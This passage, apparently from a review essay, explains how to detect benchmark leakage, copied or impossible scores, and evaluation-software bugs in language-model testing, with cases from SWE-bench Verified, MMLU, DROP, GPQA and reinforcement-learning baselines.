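Σ *C*(*B*, *i*) (1/*K*)^*i* (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B* − *i*), summed from *i* = *t* to *B*

where *C*(*B*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phrases out of *B*. With ten options and a single phrase, a clean model has a 10% chance of looking guilty. With eight phrases, the chance of seven or more successes is 0.000073%. This holds even for a model that always answers "A", because the randomness is in the planted answers and not in the model.

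Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, which they trained for one pass through the altered test. They used eight phrases on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. The trained models gave the planted answer for all eight phrases in nine of the ten model-benchmark pairs, and for seven in the tenth. The untrained models gave it for at most one. The method was less reliable for written replies, where the planted pattern was an opening sentence, and one trained model produced only four of the eight patterns. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 5.02% for that result, but its formula gives 0.50%.

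The method can miss leaks even though its false-positive rate is low. A developer could remove the phrases before training, or the model might not learn the pattern. The method also cannot help with benchmarks that are already public. A model might pick up the pattern by learning from another model's outputs, so a positive result would not prove that its own developer had used the test.

### SWE-bench Verified

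SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problems in public Python projects. A model is given a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works. The original programmers' fixes serve as reference solutions, and they are often in models' training data because the projects are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. Such a test acts like a wrong answer key because it fails correct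 repairs unless they happen to share an arbitrary detail with the original one.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. This shows that GPT-5.2 had some information about the later code, but that information could have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark.

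OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. It published one strong example from each model. GPT-5.2 reproduced the central condition in a fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task and its fix, including line numbers.

Some examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2's hint nearly stated the condition, though the original repair also checked for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that short passages cannot separate memorisation from predictability. The repair deleted the comment that Claude quoted, so the model could have learned it from any copy of the project made before the repair. Gemini's answer is the most convincing, because its prompt contained only the task's identifying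 number and nobody could work out the line numbers from that.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so the examples cannot show how much leaks raised any model's score. When it ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it now recommends, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

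## Copied scores and shared test software

Testing for leaked questions requires a model's answers to individual items. Many published tables give only one score per model and benchmark, so they provide much less evidence of whether one author copied another's results.

A matching score is usually poor evidence of copying, because two careful tests of the same model should give about the same result. If the model chooses its words partly at random, though, the results will not often be identical. Suppose a benchmark has 198 items, and a model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 4 across runs. Two independent runs would then produce the same total about 7% of the time. Luck could easily explain one exact match in a large table, but it would be a poor explanation for a whole column of them. However, if both testers turned off the randomness and used the same software, their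 separate runs could match every time.

Shared mistakes are more informative. If two tables share a misprint, or a figure that the original tester has since corrected, one author probably copied the other or both copied a third. This kind of copying is common in scholars' reference lists. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a survey of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. Thirty-four of them, or 23%, repeated the book's error, perhaps often by copying it from a third paper. The true rate may have been higher, since anyone who copied a correct version of the reference left no trace.

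### Impossible scores

A reader can detect some wrong scores without knowing the right ones. The idea comes from psychology, where Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) in 2016. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198 items, so every score from a single run is a multiple of 1/198, or about 0.505 percentage points. A model that answers 147 questions correctly scores 74.2%, and one that answers 148 correctly scores 74.7%, so no single run can score 74.5%. Of the 1,001 scores from 0.0% to 100.0% with one decimal place, only 199 are possible.

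The test works only if the steps between possible scores are larger than one unit in the last printed digit. On the 14,042 items of MMLU the steps are about 0.007 points, so every score with one or two decimal places is possible. Averaging over several runs also weakens the test, because the average of *r* runs on 198 items is a multiple of 1/(198*r*). With three runs, 595 of the 1,001 scores with one decimal place are possible. With five runs, all but ten are possible, and with six or more, every score is. Evaluators tend to average the most runs on small benchmarks, where the test would otherwise work best.

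An impossible score often means only that the description of the test is incomplete. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports GPQA Diamond scores of 41.8% and 36.7% for two training methods, each run once. One pass through 198 questions cannot produce either score; the nearest possible scores are 41.9% and 36.9%. Averages of three passes could produce both, so the researchers may have tested each model more than once. The match does not confirm this, because three passes can produce about 60% of all scores reported to one decimal place.

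If a second table contained the same impossible score for what its author called a new run, that would be good evidence of copying. This method has not yet been tested on language models.

### Working out a method from its scores

When a paper gives several scores for one test, they must also be consistent with one another. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) developed checks for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy. For example, accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two classes, so it cannot be higher than both. Their software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), uses the reported scores, their numerical precision and a description of the experiment to determine whether any set of right and wrong answers could have produced those scores.

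These checks can sort results by the method that produced them, much as Gingerich sorted ephemerides by their tables. One example comes from tests of programs that find blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers score only the pixels in the disc, while others score the whole photograph. A program that labels 94% of the disc correctly, and all of the easy dark area, scores 94% by the first method and 95.8% by the second. Researchers seldom report which method they used. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in 100 papers against both and found that about 30% fitted neither. Each of the others fitted only one, which showed the method used.

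In another case, they identified a specific mistake. A dataset for predicting premature birth has 38 positive records and 262 negative ones. One paper reported scores averaged over five parts of the data, but none of the 918 ways of dividing the records could have produced them. The scores would have been possible if the researchers had first added artificial positive records, bringing the number of positives to 244, and then included the artificial records in the test data. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the enlarged dataset can be divided in 2.6 million ways and only one has to fit. But another team had already reproduced 11 papers with suspiciously good results and concluded that this mistake was the most likely cause.

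Fazekas and Kovács also found inconsistent scores in influential papers on skin lesions. Later researchers often repeat those scores when they rank their own methods against earlier ones.

### A wrong baseline that spread

Limozin and colleagues document a similar case for language models. Developers usually teach a model to reason in two stages, first training it on worked solutions and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Several papers reported that mixing the stages worked better, but the baseline scores they used were too low.

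Two bugs in widely used training software caused much of the problem. The more serious one entered a package called DeepSpeed in September 2024. With a certain memory-saving setting, the software processed each batch of examples in portions but updated the model using only the first portion. Fixing both bugs raised a Qwen model's average score after the first stage of training from 48.3 to 54.0. With correct software, the full two-stage method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best published mixed method averaged 53.2.

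The low scores spread in two ways. The developers of LUFFY, one of the mixed methods, trained their baseline with the faulty software. The paper on Prefix-RFT, another mixed method, then reused LUFFY's baseline scores. The common source is a program in the first case and a set of results in the second. The baseline scores correctly measured a badly trained model, so they were not misprints or marking errors.

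Limozin and colleagues found the problem by reading code and retraining models. Comparing the published averages could have misled them, because two unrelated faults produced the same average. The baseline for a third method, SRFT, was weak mainly because its developers had used different training settings, including a learning rate ten times lower. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it also averaged 48.3. The two faulty baselines did differ on individual benchmarks, scoring 43.8 and 46.5 on MMLU-Pro, for example.

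Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than official or standardised tests did. Because low baselines are common, similarly low baselines in two papers may come from separate mistakes.

### Three versions of MMLU

Test software can be a common source too. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's Llama models scored much lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code that ran MMLU.

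The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and ignored all other possible outputs. Stanford's Helm required the model to produce the correct letter. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly. The table shows six of the eight models that Hugging Face tested with all three programs.

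| Model | Original code | Helm | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The Harness scored Llama 65B about 15 points lower than the original code did, which put the model behind Falcon 40B, but it scored the three weakest models 7 to 10 points higher. The method affected every model run through it, just as a wrong parameter in a planetary table affects every position calculated from it. Two laboratories using the Harness could both have reported 48.8% for Llama 65B without seeing each other's work.

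EleutherAI then changed the Harness to match the original code. A later table that still gives 48.8% must come from the old version, directly or through another table. A small slip in Hugging Face's post could also help trace copies, because the text gives the original code's score for Llama 65B as 63.7% and the table gives 63.6%. Anyone who repeats 63.7% may have taken it from the text, but a fresh run could also differ by 0.1 points.

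### Misread answers

Later in 2023, Hugging Face added DROP, a benchmark in which models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes two faults in the test software. When a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the software failed to recognise the number and marked it wrong. The software also ended each reply at the first full stop, so a model that tried to write 12.25 was left with 12, and no model got any decimal answer right.

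The second fault also penalised some of the better models. After answering, they copied the format of the examples in the prompt and began another passage, and the software counted the extra words against them. Falcon 180B and Mistral 7B scored far lower than expected, while Yi 34B did well. The Harness had closely followed DROP's official code, so Hugging Face concluded that DROP needed new scoring code and removed the benchmark from the leaderboard.

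A similar fault affected the leaderboard's mathematics test until 2025. Models had to introduce each answer with a set phrase, and the software often failed to read answers in any other form. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that better software raised the average score of 3,751 models by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in a box, which the old software could not read.

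Faults like this can look like evidence of descent. Models from one family often share a style of answering, so the software will mark many of the same items wrong for all of them. Those shared failures may reflect a common origin for the style, but they are not shared false beliefs, and an investigator who had only the marks could not tell the difference.

### A bug kept for the sake of comparison

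Some software faults remain in use long after they are discovered. Many programs that forecast time series, such as electricity use, are derived from the code for a 2021 model called Informer. That code tested forecasts in batches and discarded the last batch if it was incomplete. With a test set of 2,161 forecasts, it would discard 17 if the batch size were 32 and 113, or about 5%, if the batch size were 256. According to *SparseTSF* (2024), large batches made results on two small datasets look significantly better.

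Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, checked the code of 16 forecasting projects. In September 2026, five still discarded forecasts by default, not counting one project whose code predates the bug report. The developers of xPatch, one of the five, say they keep the bug so that their results match published baselines, and they point readers to separate results without it. Copying can also spread a correction. The developers of another model, FITS, reran older models after fixing the bug, and *SparseTSF* took its baselines from those corrected results.

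### Shared seeds and prompts

Even correct software can make errors coincide, depending on how a tester runs it. Ali studied this by having individual models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times. A model's knowledge does not change between runs, so if its answers to many questions tend to be right together in some runs and wrong together in others, the cause must be something those answers share within a run.

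One candidate is the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. In 12 experiments, Ali used a different seed for every answer. In another experiment, all the questions in a run shared one seed. In two more, they shared a randomly chosen set of worked examples in the prompt.

Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions that a model answered inconsistently. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of correlations is high when many questions rise and fall together. Unrelated questions also show some correlation by chance, but for large tables the eigenvalue should stay below about

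(1 + √(number of questions / number of runs))²

For Llama-3-8B, with 173 such questions and 100 runs, this limit is 5.36. The table gives the main results for two models on MMLU.

| Model and conditions | Chance limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one seed per run | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one set of examples per run | 3.86 | 4.77 |
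| Llama-3-8B, separate seeds | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, one set of examples per run | 6.89 | 11.31 |

All three experiments with a shared seed or prompt exceeded the limit, and none of the 12 with separate seeds did. But the test would usually miss a small group of linked questions. In simulations with nine, it detected the link at most a quarter of the time.

A shared seed has this effect because every question receives the same random numbers. If they favour "B" in one run, the model gains marks where B is correct and loses them elsewhere. These gains and losses cancel out, so the problem doesn't show in the total score. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters.

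Comparisons between models can mislead in a similar way. The letter preference behind the largest shared pattern in Ali's 24 models depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without it, the pattern's eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0, within the range expected from differences in skill alone. Removing any other single model left the eigenvalue above 47. The weaker pattern that remained after Ali controlled for letter position may be partly due to the marking. The software could not read 1.3% of the replies and marked them wrong, which affected 217 of the 500 questions. When Ali dropped those questions, the pattern was no longer statistically significant, though a pattern would also be harder to detect in the smaller set.

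### Records needed to test independence

The most useful record is the model's full reply to every question. Llama-3-8B answered 173 of Ali's 500 questions inconsistently. If two independent runs had, on average, a 70% chance of agreeing on whether each of these answers was right, the chance of their agreeing on all 173 would be at most about one in 10²⁶. An outsider could therefore distinguish a copied set of answers from a new run, even if both had the same total score. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent within a run, which Ali's experiments with separate seeds support.

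That calculation fails if both testers used the same seed, since their runs could then produce the same answers without any copying. An outsider therefore needs the seeds and the other settings that control randomness. The outsider also needs the exact prompts, including any worked examples, because two tests that share them may share errors.

With full replies, an outsider can also re-mark the answers using different software. Hugging Face did this for DROP by cutting the saved replies at the first line break and recalculating the scores. It could not repair the decimal answers, because the software had stopped the models before they finished them. Records of the software version and the answer key would show whether two results could share a marking fault. Hugging Face identified the exact versions of the Harness and Helm it compared, and Stanford CRFM, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding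 (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), promises all the raw prompts and predictions behind its scores.

A dishonest tester could still copy someone else's answers and change a few. If the model is open, an outsider could check for this by rerunning some items with the stated seed, prompts and software. Reruns can match the original answers closely. When Ali collected the 24 models' answers a second time with the randomness turned off, only 6 of 48,000 differed.
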